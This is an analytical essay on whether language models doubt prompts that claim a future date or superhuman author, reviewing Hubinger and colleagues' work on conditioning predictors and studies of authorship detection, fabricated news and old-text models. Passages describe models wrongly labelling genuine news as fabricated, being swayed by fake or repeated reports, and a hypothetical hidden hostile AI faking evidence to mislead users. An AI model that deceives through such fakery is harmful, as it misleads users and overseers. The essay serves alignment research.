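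In the few reports from actual use, GPT-3 fell back on familiar kinds of document. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* mentions preliminary tests with questions whose answers depended on the model's own output. GPT-3 seemed to draw on how people usually react to GPT-3's text. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reproduces one of janus's looping texts, a draft of software documentation that repeats "and" line after line and then turns into an essay about how to use GPT-2. Similarly, a textbook that starts repeating itself could turn into a blog post about what language models write when asked for the physics of 2150.

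### Details that do not fit

Prompts can also contradict themselves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video with subtle violations of the laws of physics. A model that detects these violations may treat the video as a scene from an animated film, or as something else that people in the world have simulated. It would then continue the video without correcting the violations, because they are normal in that kind of recording.

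In janus's Victorian story, a character took out a mobile phone. The model continued as though the scene were a dream, a simulation or an odd kind of science fiction, and the characters began to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and ask whether it was real. Astral Codex Ten describes each step as predictable, although the end result is strange.

An equally small detail could make the 2150 textbook look fake. Suppose its first exercise asks students to time a falling ball with their smartphones. Schools in 2150 might conceivably still have smartphones, but a careless hoaxer or a satirist would be much more likely to mention them than a real author in 2150. Users often add details to make a prompt convincing, but each one is another chance to make a mistake. If each of twenty details has an independent 5 percent chance of clashing with the rest, the chance of at least one clash is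 $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

The model can also introduce clashes, and these may be much subtler than a phone. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave a contemporary model examples of prose from an earlier period and found that its output did not match the period's style. Fine-tuning (further training on selected texts) made the imitations good enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from authentic historical writing. Imitating prose from the future is harder, because plenty of real examples survive from the past but none exist from, say, 2150.

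Even in a perfectly consistent text, a character can find clues that he is being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. As the questions turned increasingly to business decisions, the Gates in the text might reasonably conclude that he was in a simulation, and it is unclear how he would react.

### Ruling out a single reading

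A user who keeps getting science fiction may try to write a prompt that could not belong to a story. Suppose the prompt rules out fiction completely, and the details that do so are equally likely under every other reading. If the probability of fiction was $f$, the probability of each other reading is then divided by $1-f$, so their proportions to one another stay the same.

With invented figures for the 2150 textbook, and the same one in a hundred million for the genuine reading as in the earlier worked example, the probabilities would be:

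| Reading | Original prompt | Fiction ruled out | Fiction and forgery ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgery | 4% | 40% | 0 |
| Honest overclaiming | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| Error | 2% | 20% | 33% |
| A prompt or the model's own output | 1% | 10% | 17% |
| Genuine | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6 million |

Ruling out fiction makes the genuine reading ten times as probable, but it is still negligible. The user will notice that the stories have stopped. Instead, 70 percent of samples now come from forgers and overclaimers, and these look far more like physics than the stories did. The output may therefore seem much better, even though it is still almost never real future physics. The clearest practical gain is that the error reading rises from 2 to 20 percent, so the user gets a sound textbook from 2015 more often.

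Most additions to a prompt affect some of the remaining readings more than others. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* considers opening Jane's story with an assurance that it is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". The essay argues that this fails because, in a phrase it borrows from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, "there is no outside-text". The assurance is part of the same document as the story, so a predictor can treat both as unreliable.

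Stating in the prompt that a text is not fiction can even make the genuine reading less probable. Suppose 3 percent of all documents that fit the rest of the prompt include such a statement, and nearly all of these come from storytellers and hoaxers. Writers of real textbooks have no reason to include it, so perhaps one genuine textbook in a thousand does. Adding the statement then reduces the probability of the genuine reading to about a thirtieth of what it was.

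The essay advises writing prompts that would be implausible coming from any kind of author who would not do what the user wants. This can work well when the wanted author is fairly common, such as a competent assistant who knows the capital of France. But for the 2150 textbook, a cataloguer's typing error starts out two million times as probable as the genuine reading. The user would have to cut the odds of an error by that factor just to make the two equally probable, and do something similar for every other false reading, including any the user has not thought of.

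## Whether real models make this inference

Real networks may follow cruder rules than the ideal predictor that the four premises describe. Only experiments can show how they treat a prompt that claims a superhuman author or a future date, and few have tested this directly.

### What training rewards

A network might simply treat headings as true. It would then be wrong about a physics textbook dated 2150, but that mistake would barely increase its training loss.

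The earlier example of a credulous model, which gave false claims of authorship even odds, extends to any probability $p$. Over the whole document, the model's loss is at most $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits higher than that of a predictor that rejects the claim outright:

| Probability given to the false claim | Largest extra loss per document |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 1% | 0.015 bits |
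| 1 in 100 million | 0.00000001 bits |

Nearly all of the possible reduction in training loss comes from lowering the predicted probability of a genuine claim to 1 percent. Below that, these documents provide almost no further training signal, so they could teach a network to doubt such claims without teaching it how much to doubt them. The difference would matter to a user, because an ideal predictor would write as the genuine author of the 2150 textbook about once in a hundred million samples, while a network that had stopped at 1 percent would try to do so about once in a hundred.

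However, a network also learns about sources from all its other documents. In the earlier example, the spelling "colour" marks an author as probably British. When that spelling has appeared, a network that ignores it loses about 1.3 bits on average in predicting whether the next word is "lorry". That is more than it would lose over an entire document by giving a false claim of authorship even odds. Clues like this turn up in nearly every text. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about dates, which a model has to estimate because its training data mix articles from many periods.

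A network that has learned to estimate dates and authors from ordinary clues may use the same skill to infer that a page headed 2150 was not written in 2150. It could also reach that answer by a shortcut. Future dates in the training data appear mostly in fiction, so the network could follow a simple rule that a future date means a story, without representing anything about when its data ended. Inference and the shortcut give the same result when the only clue is a future date, but they are more likely to differ on subtler conflicts, such as a newspaper report of snow in New York in July.

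### Early tests on GPT-3.5

In tests described in January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues showed excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, and asked whether the articles were authentic. The model often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even if nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

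GPT-3.5's rejections of future-dated articles fit a loose association between odd-looking dates and fiction better than they fit the predicted inference. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. If it rejected future dates because its data ended in about 2022, it should have rejected 2100 at least as readily as 2050. It also accepted a report of snow in July and a report of Democratic success in midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms. Hubinger and colleagues described these results informally, without counts, and concluded only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

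They also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present, using "today" for the actual present even when the prompt set a future date and told it to write accordingly. They thought that current models, when asked about the future, mostly predict text from a different version of the present, but said this is hard to confirm without good tools for examining a network's internal workings.

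In their other test, naming the research organisation ARC in the prompt led GPT-3.5 to generate a claim of a full solution to the alignment problem. The test originally used a future date instead of ARC's name, but they removed that version after the newspaper tests convinced them that the date's effect was not clearly real. They ran each remaining prompt only once, at temperature zero. These were demonstrations on post-trained models that are now almost four years old. The older base model davinci produced mostly repetition and memorised text at temperature zero, though it too seemed not to predict a real solution under that title.

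### Recognising an author

To make the inference, a model must be able to tell from a text who probably wrote it. The best current models do this very well. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and a short prompt, with no web access and no list of candidates (*Frontier models need only one text*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written in 2020 for the machine-learning conference ICML. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing. It was right 87 percent of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25 percent.

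Success at naming an author depended on how much of the author's writing the model had probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of none of 91 stories by unknown authors. The skill is also recent. In a test on 860 documents, models had to say whether a person or an AI had written the prose, and whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o (2024) got both right for 27 percent of the documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59 percent, and the best models of late 2026 for about 91 percent.

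A date before 2022 is a reason to think that a person wrote a text, because few people used language models then, but anyone could have typed the date. To test whether models trust such dates, Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question changed, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. On the question of who had the ideas, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 verdicts from human to AI and one from AI to human.

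The stronger models therefore relied on the writing itself and gave little weight to the stated year, as they should if false claims are easy to make. Still, in 9.5 percent of its explanations of fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that the text must predate language models because of a date in it. When it used that argument on texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. Those texts may have been harder to judge anyway, so the date may not have caused all the errors.

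These were post-trained models answering a direct question about authorship, and a model could answer such questions well without using that information when it continues a text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), also from November 2026, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models had to say whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to make the same judgment.

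The probes did far better than the models' answers. Given a random human text and a random AI text, a typical probe would pick the AI one about 83 percent of the time for chat messages cut to 25 words, 97 percent for newspaper passages and more than 99 percent for textbook summaries. The models' answers were mostly near chance, and some were worse. The post-trained Qwen3 8B would have picked the AI newspaper passage only 24 percent of the time. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

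The probe results are more relevant to how a base model continues a text, because the network can use information about the author to predict the next word even if it cannot use that information to answer a question. Laubrock's experiments show that the networks contain this information, but did not test whether it affects what they write. Simple word counts separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the networks may have picked up little more than vocabulary and style. The gap between probes and answers also weakens the evidence from the GPT-3.5 newspaper tests, which relied entirely on answers. The model's erratic answers about 2050 and 2100 may poorly reflect a more consistent internal representation.

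Laubrock also tested how models use a base rate, which matters because the argument assumes that claims of superhuman authorship are almost never true. Laubrock told the models in the prompt that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts in the study were by AI. Going from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an observer who believed the stated share would shift its log odds by 4 bits on every text. The base models shifted by between about a quarter of a bit and 2 bits. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by more than 4 bits, and the largest shift was almost 16.

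The base models' small shift might not be a mistake. The sentence is part of the same text as everything else in the prompt, and an ideal predictor could reasonably treat it as possibly false, as it would a story's claim to be 100 percent true. But a network that neglected base rates would show the same small shift, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct. The post-trained models shifted more than they should have even if the sentence was true. This suggests that a bare statement about where a text came from may sway a chatbot more easily than a base model. The evidence is limited, because post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, and naming the human share first cut the shift in one of them by about half.

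The base rate in this experiment came from the prompt. The argument depends on a base rate that a network would have to learn from millions of training documents, and the study did not measure that.

### Disbelief of recent events

Models in everyday use often encounter true reports of events that happened after their training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how four models from 2026 judge such reports. They assembled 195 sets of news passages, each with one fabricated passage and four genuine ones. They showed the models each passage separately, with the current date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

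The models labeled 98 percent of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46 percent of the genuine news passages. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. There were four genuine passages for every fake, so about two thirds of the passages labeled fabricated were genuine. A fake was only about twice as likely as a genuine passage to get that label, so the label provided about one bit of evidence.

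Yet the models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fake, picking the right one in 94 percent of sets. They could evidently identify the most suspicious passage, but they greatly overestimated the number of fakes when they weren't given it.

This is the best recent measurement of models rejecting true text from after their training, but it doesn't show that the dates were the reason. The question itself suggests that something may be wrong, and the test included no older news for comparison, so a model might be equally suspicious of a genuine report from 2019. The argument also requires a predictor that doubts an attribution without being prompted. When three of the models used fabricated articles as evidence for forecasts, without being asked whether the articles were real, their written reasoning questioned the reported event in only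 about 4 to 6 percent of cases.

Models can also reject a true report because the event seems unlikely, whatever its date. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that labeled a genuine video about a construction accident fake because it judged the accident, in which a steel bar impaled someone, "highly improbable". Such an accident is improbable on any given building site, but reporters cover accidents because they are unusual, so a good predictor would estimate how often reports of such accidents are true. It would likewise estimate how often claims of superhuman authorship are true.

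Economists developed the fake date test to measure whether a model can forecast past events without hindsight, not whether it makes this inference. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used one prompt that sets the date as May 15, 2005, gives current economic statistics, and asks for the US interest rate a year later. It also forbids the model to use any knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt gives the same statistics and the same ban but sets the date long after the model's release. A model that obeyed the ban would make the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested passed.

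The stated date therefore affected the forecasts. The most likely reason is that a real date helps a model recall what happened, so we still don't know whether the model accepted the future date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge. A predictor that doubted the stated date would use later knowledge, because someone today who plays a forecaster in 2005 knows about the 2008 crash. But a model that accepted the date and couldn't set aside what it had learned would do the same.

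### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test a model whose training data stop in 1930 on almost a century of real texts from its future. Several groups have built such models. The largest at its release in April 2026 was Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

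Researchers gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured their surprisal, or how improbable the text was under the model, in bits per byte. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, using the paper's own model and others trained on old text. Surprisal was higher for events after those models' cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it changed little across the whole period.

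So these models do separate the past from the future in some sense, but high surprise doesn't show that a model treats the stated date as false. Luo and colleagues scored the description of each event together with its year, so high surprise could reflect unfamiliar words, unforeseen events, an implausible date or all of these. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would find a sentence about television hard to predict even if it treated the sentence's 1950 date as true.

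The models give more vivid results when asked about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie generated a picture of 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants, iron railways cross the continent, and steamships link London and New York in ten days. Talkie's output also described a second world war as unlikely, though it included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a smaller model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and its output explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

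The steamships are odd, because the fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days in 1930. Talkie's idea of 2026 seems to be older than its cutoff. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post on the historian's blog Res Obscura, offers an explanation. When 100 copies of Talkie were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One answer to another question named Buchanan as the current US president and Lincoln as his expected successor. The wording of a prompt could shift the period. For example, a request phrased in a more modern way produced a poem supposedly published in the *New York Times*.

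This looks like a simple kind of source inference, in which the model uses a prompt's style to infer which decade the text probably comes from. The chat version of Talkie may also lean towards the nineteenth century because its further training used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, one of them from 1859. Either way, a prompt written in 2026 in today's English did not lead the model to place itself in 2026, or even in 1930.

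These answers don't show that Talkie would disbelieve a text from the future. Someone asked about 2026 in 1860 would also describe steamships and railways. The question calls for a forecast, so a forecast from the period is the right continuation. Testing the argument would require a text presented as written in a later decade.

The most careful work on asking models to write from a given date covers only past dates. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions, each set in a specific context between 1831 and 1930, such as *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. It tests, among other things, whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that ask for missing words or sentences, Talkie's base version did so 39.5 percent of the time, against 18.2 percent for a version of Talkie trained on the web.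 When models wrote their own answers, however, commercial models did better than those trained only on old text. Reasoning models could also usually recognise that their own weak answers were worse than the alternatives. If the same holds for texts from the future, a model might write an unconvincing page and then treat it as evidence that the claimed authorship is false.

### A test that seems to be missing

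Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model trained only on old text continues a document dated after its cutoff. Such a test would show fairly directly whether the model writes its own period's idea of the future. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of models trained on old Polish text, lists two existing model families that would suit it. Ranke-4B has models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

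To separate disbelief from ignorance, an experiment could measure the probability that the 1913 model assigns to existing passages. This would be better than giving the model the masthead of a 1938 newspaper and reading what it writes. The model has no training data from 1938, so its page would look old-fashioned whether or not it treated the date as true.

A researcher could collect two kinds of passage from before 1913, leaving both out of the training data. One would consist of ordinary newspaper reports on court cases, prices and the like, with nothing in them that points to a particular year. The other would come from stories of the period that pose as newspaper reports from the future. The researcher would put the same masthead above every passage, vary only its date, and calculate for each date

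$$D(\text{date})=\log_2 P(\text{ordinary report}\mid\text{date})-\log_2 P(\text{future story}\mid\text{date}),$$

averaged over many pairs of passages. The value of $D$ at any one date would depend on which passages the researcher had chosen, but a change in $D$ from one date to another could only come from the date.

If the argument is right about real networks, $D$ should drop for dates after each model's cutoff, 1913 for one and 1946 for the other, because a masthead with such a date suggests fiction. A network that treats every heading as true would show no drop. A drop that moved with the cutoff would still not prove that the network was inferring sources, since the shortcut from future dates to fiction would produce the same shift. To separate the two explanations, the researcher could add mastheads with subtler faults, such as a Sunday edition of a paper that never appeared on Sundays.

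Free samples would still be worth collecting to see what kind of page the model writes. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier that estimates when a passage was published, which could be used to check whether a page dated 1938 reads like writing from 1938, 1913 or 1860. Human judges alone would be unreliable. In a small study by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, two humanities scholars mistook about 40 percent of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text.

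Leaks in the training data would make the result harder to interpret. Talkie can name the US president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, although its data should end in 1930. Some old books carry later introductions, and some modern documents are catalogued under the wrong date. A model trained on enough real text from after its supposed cutoff might reasonably treat a 1938 masthead as less likely to be fake.

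### Disbelief about ability

A model could treat a text as coming from 2150 and still assign a low probability to its author having unified physics. It could also treat an author as real and alive today but assign a low probability to their being able to do what the prompt says. Evidence on how models treat claims about dates is therefore only weak evidence of how they treat claims about ability, which have been tested much less often.

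The GPT-3.5 test with the full solution to the alignment problem is one of the few tests of this inference. But GPT-3.5 could not have solved the problem under any title, so adding ARC's name could not reveal an ability that the title alone had failed to bring out. Ordinary prompts such as "you are an expert" are no better as a test, because the training data contain plenty of writing by real experts.

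In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, models continued a kind of text that no author in their training data could have written. The researchers showed models trained only on text from before 1931 several working Python programs, then asked them to solve problems by writing new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. One model replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

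The prompts in this experiment contained examples, with no claim that the author was a brilliant programmer. The models extended the pattern, much as GPT-3 had extended addition to new sums, even though the training data contained no such author. This counts against the strictest version of the premise that a predictor writes what would follow in its training distribution, though the programs were very simple.

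A full test of disbelief about ability would need a task with known answers that a base model can do and people cannot. Author recognition could work, since hardly anyone could name the writers of thousands of anonymous passages, and the work of Desai and colleagues suggests that a base model behind a leading chatbot could name many of them. A developer could give that base model the same passages in three prompts. The first would be a table from a publisher's records, with earlier passages and their correct authors filled in. The second would be a forum thread in which readers guess who wrote each passage. The third would introduce a superintelligent AI that can identify any writer, and stop just before its answer.

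If the argument is right, the model should do best with the table, as in the earlier example of the prime factors. In the forum thread it should guess as readers do, and after the introduction of the superintelligence it should write whatever name would suit the story. If the introduction worked as well as the table, the model would be showing its full ability in response to an unsupported claim, and the argument would be wrong about that model.

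## Evidence in the prompt that is hard to fake

A text predictor may doubt a claim of superhuman authorship because almost anyone could have written that claim. A user can address this without changing the predictor, by adding evidence to the prompt that very few people could have produced. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit a serious prompt and an April Fools' joke equally well. They suggest conditioning on more observations. For example, the prompt could show that the textbook was online on several different days and did not first appear on 1 April. It could also include detailed technical reviews from other sources, news reports from reliable outlets, and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers who agree that the solution is valid. Hubinger and colleagues call this "getting more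 cameras", and they expect it to deal with the problem of fiction in the long run.

### Ten reviews and one writer

Suppose the odds in favour of the genuine reading start at one to a billion, as before, and the user adds ten items, such as reviews and news reports. If each item is eight times as likely on the genuine reading as on the false ones, it provides three bits of evidence. If the items are also independent, together they provide 30 bits, which multiplies the odds by 8¹⁰, or slightly more than a billion, bringing them to about even.

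Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that if the claim of superhuman authorship is false, nine favourable reviews don't make a tenth any more likely. That might be roughly true if ten strangers had each examined the textbook and each had a small chance of missing its flaws. But if one person wrote the textbook and all ten reviews, the later reviews add almost no evidence, like the further details from the careful hoaxer described earlier.

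Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of false documents in which a single writer made up all the supporting items, and suppose that this writer includes each item as often as it would accompany a genuine textbook. In the other false documents the items are independent and eight times less likely. With $n$ items, the likelihood ratio in favour of the genuine reading is

$$L(n)=\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,8^{-n}+\varepsilon}.$$

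This never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, however many items the user adds. If one false document in a thousand has a single writer who produced every item, the limit is a thousand, or about ten bits.

A forger can also be too thorough. Real reviewers are busy, and some of them dislike good books. Suppose that a genuine textbook would have each item 80 percent of the time and an ordinary hoax 10 percent of the time, while the single forger never leaves one out. The likelihood ratios are then:

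| Supporting items | All independent | Single writer behind 1 in 1,000 | Same, but the writer never omits an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 | 256 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 804 | 372 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 970 | 324 |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 1,000 | 107 |

In the last column, every item after the fourth makes the genuine reading less likely. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police identity parades. In a properly run parade, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. In a badly run parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If the police run one parade in a hundred badly and guilt starts at even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent certain. If they run only one in ten thousand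 badly, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned.

Reviews can also be partly dependent, for example because several reviewers relied on the same expert. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for reports with normally distributed errors. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, $k$ reports provide as much information as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above two. Applied loosely to the textbook, this would reduce the 30 bits to about five and a half.

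One false document in a thousand is a generous assumption, since a novelist who wants ten glowing reviews can just write them. An ordinary language model receives the whole prompt as a single text, so a forger can fake ten sources by typing ten headings. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind a more capable predictor, one that can condition on a review actually appearing on a particular website. To fake ten of those observations, a forger would have to gain access to ten websites.

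### How real models count sources

A predictor trained on news should give substantial probability to several reports sharing a source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9 percent of a sample of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They regard this as a lower bound because their sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection, so it was missing the matching article for many copies.

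The researchers also tested whether models discount repeated reports that come from a single source. They made up claims about invented people, showed them to four models as news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the false claims when it saw one report, and 71 percent when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

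Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, handled copies better. Its acceptance rate rose only from 64 to 76 percent, which could be chance, and fell to zero when the note was included. But it accepted every false claim when three outlets reported it in different words, and someone inventing reviews for a textbook would naturally vary the wording. The experiment shows how the models count agreement, but none of these claims was improbable in itself, so it doesn't show whether three reviews could overcome odds of a billion to one.

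The best recent models can account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when they are given the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and stated exactly how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a dependence of 0.3, and one if they are copies. When the errors were unrelated, an instruction to count each source only once made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate. Their error grew by almost exactly the amount that following the instruction would introduce, so their answers without it must have been very nearly right. But a prompt about a textbook from the future doesn't state how often one person writes all the reviews, so the model has to estimate that itself.

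Models can also be swayed by evidence that carries no information. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test with four-option questions in which the prompt reported the answer of a predictor that was right 25 percent of the time. That is no better than chance, so the predictor's answer carries zero bits of information, yet both models tested moved substantially towards it. They did so even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 0 percent, which should have moved them away from its answer. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a source for a statement also changes how much weight models give the statement, even if nothing authenticates the source.

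So many typed endorsements may influence a real chatbot more than they should. This is a doubtful advantage for the user, because a model that accepts weak evidence for a superhuman author would presumably accept it for a crank as well. These tests, too, measured answers to questions rather than continuations.

### Signatures, factors and proofs

Evidence favours a superhuman author over an imitator only if the imitator is unable to produce it. The signed testimonials on Hubinger and colleagues' list come close to meeting this condition. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, but producing it without the secret key would take an impractical amount of computation.

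A digital signature looks much like a row of random characters, so to verify text marked "signed by Alice", the predictor has to know Alice's public key and carry out the check. Even a valid signature shows only that someone with her key signed. The user also needs real researchers to sign a testimonial for a textbook that does not exist. Honest researchers would refuse, and signatures from dishonest ones would be evidence of a conspiracy rather than of a good textbook.

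The prime factors of a very large number can be checked without trusting the person who supplies them. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that its makers published as a challenge, and nobody has published the factors. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but a random guess has less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of being right. It matters that someone else chose the number because, as with the table of primes discussed earlier, anyone can "factor" a huge number by picking two primes first and multiplying them.

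A thousand bits would be far more evidence than the user needs, but the factors provide less, because an imitator could have got them without guessing. The makers might have leaked them, or a government might have a secret computer that can find them. Suppose that one human imitator in a trillion has the factors in one of these ways, and that one superhuman author in a thousand would print them. The likelihood ratio is then a billion. This is as strong as the evidence from ten independent reviews, and it doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is.

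A correct proof of an open problem is similar but less clear evidence of a superhuman author, because human mathematicians sometimes prove open problems too. Unless the proof is well beyond human ability, it mostly raises the probability that the author is a gifted human mathematician, since they are much more common than superhuman authors.

The main practical obstacle is that users must already have the evidence they put in the prompt. Someone who could factor RSA-2048 would have less need of a superhuman author, at least for factoring. Users could instead use someone else's result, such as a recent AI proof of an open problem, which might look superhuman to a model whose training data ended before the proof appeared. But a hoaxer could use the same result. Once the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared anywhere, a novelist can copy them onto a title page, and a predictor that accounts for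 this will give them little more weight than an unsupported claim.

A user could prevent copying by tying the evidence to the document. The user would turn the textbook's first page into a 617-digit number by a fixed public procedure and print that number's complete factorisation, which nobody would have computed for any other purpose. However, the user would need a machine that factors such numbers on demand.

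The predictor must also be able to check the evidence. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough to multiply two 309-digit numbers. If it can check only the last digits, a forger has to get only those right. The user can help by writing out the long multiplication, or every step of a proof, so that each line is easy to verify. A closing line such as "the proof checker accepted this file" does not help, because anyone can type it.

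Even a model that can check evidence may not do so. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on claims backed by fabricated statistics. When asked for a statistical review of a single claim, all six criticised it, but they also criticised sound claims. When the same claim was one of four sources, the models questioned the fabrication far less often, and the made-up numbers increased the source's influence. Wrong factors might persuade such a model as well as right ones, in which case the right ones provide no special evidence.

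If the predictor checks the factors and finds them correct, it can infer that the author can factor large numbers or knows someone who can. That skill may come from a single new algorithm or an unusual computer, so it is little evidence of knowledge of physics. In the case of the textbook dated 2150, the most likely author might now be a present-day mathematician with a remarkable machine and ordinary opinions about quantum gravity. To support the chapter on gravity, the prompt would need evidence about gravity itself, such as a table of predictions that later experiments had confirmed. A user who had that table would already have some of the physics that the prompt was meant to produce.

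A superhuman AI might still fake evidence that no human could. Hubinger and colleagues consider a hostile one that already exists in secret and can fake any observation. If the predictor gives this a probability of one in a million, and the evidence would otherwise appear in one in a billion worlds, then the odds are a thousand to one that the AI faked it. The user would then get text from a superhuman author, but one with a motive to mislead. This calculation assumes that the AI knows exactly which evidence users will choose, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge is not fully realistic.

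### Improbable evidence as a sign of a prompt

A much more ordinary alternative is that someone is writing a prompt. In the invented figures for the 2150 textbook, the genuine reading had a probability of one in a hundred million, and the possibility that the text was a prompt or the model's own output had a probability of 1 percent. If we treat the whole 1 percent as prompts, and the user finds evidence worth 30 bits against every novelist, forger, overclaimer and careless cataloguer, those explanations together become less likely than the genuine one. But a person writing a prompt can include the same evidence as easily as a real textbook could, so the prompt explanation, which is the correct one, is still a million times as probable as the genuine reading.

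One of the two responses Hubinger and colleagues describe is to keep the predictor from detecting that it is reading a prompt. A user could write many candidate prompts and keep only those that a second model classifies as real documents. This works only if the second model is at least as good as the predictor at telling prompts from real documents. The user could also leave out whatever is impossible to fake, such as a complete camera image from the future. An ideal predictor would then average over everything the image might have shown. Dates and web addresses could be added as well, though a prompt writer can make those up too.

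They doubt this response, as mentioned earlier, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Suppose a user writes a newspaper report from a future in which someone has factored RSA-2048. A real report might print the factors. The user cannot supply them, and a predictor that can multiply will detect wrong ones. In general, one detail that the predictor can check and the user could not produce is enough to expose the fake. A model as good at recognising writers as the best ones in the tests by Desai and colleagues might also recognise from style alone that the user wrote the prompt.

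This asymmetry has exceptions, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. An encryption program easily produces characters that nobody without the key can distinguish from random ones. A user can safely fake details like these, but it is hard to be sure that a long document contains no details that would reveal it as fake.

Leaving out details that are hard to fake also makes a prompt less believable. Suppose nine out of ten real reports of the factoring would print the factors, and no prompt writer can supply them. Omitting the factors then cuts the odds that a report is real by a factor of ten. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that when strong evidence is missing in this way, adding weak evidence can even make a hypothesis less likely. Another weak result suggests that many people have been investigating the hypothesis, and if it were true, one of them would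 probably have found something strong by now. Twenty enthusiastic reviews of a physics textbook would have this problem if none of them mentioned a successful experiment.

The other response is to accept that the predictor will recognise the prompt, and to train it to answer as if the observation were real. Hubinger and colleagues consider this outcome plausible but uncertain, since a network might instead learn to extend its prompts. One reason to think it could work is that people can answer a question even when they know it is hypothetical. But even a model that answers as intended might conclude that a page resembling a prompt most likely comes from a collection of prompts. The researchers suggest adding evidence against this or removing prompts from the training data.

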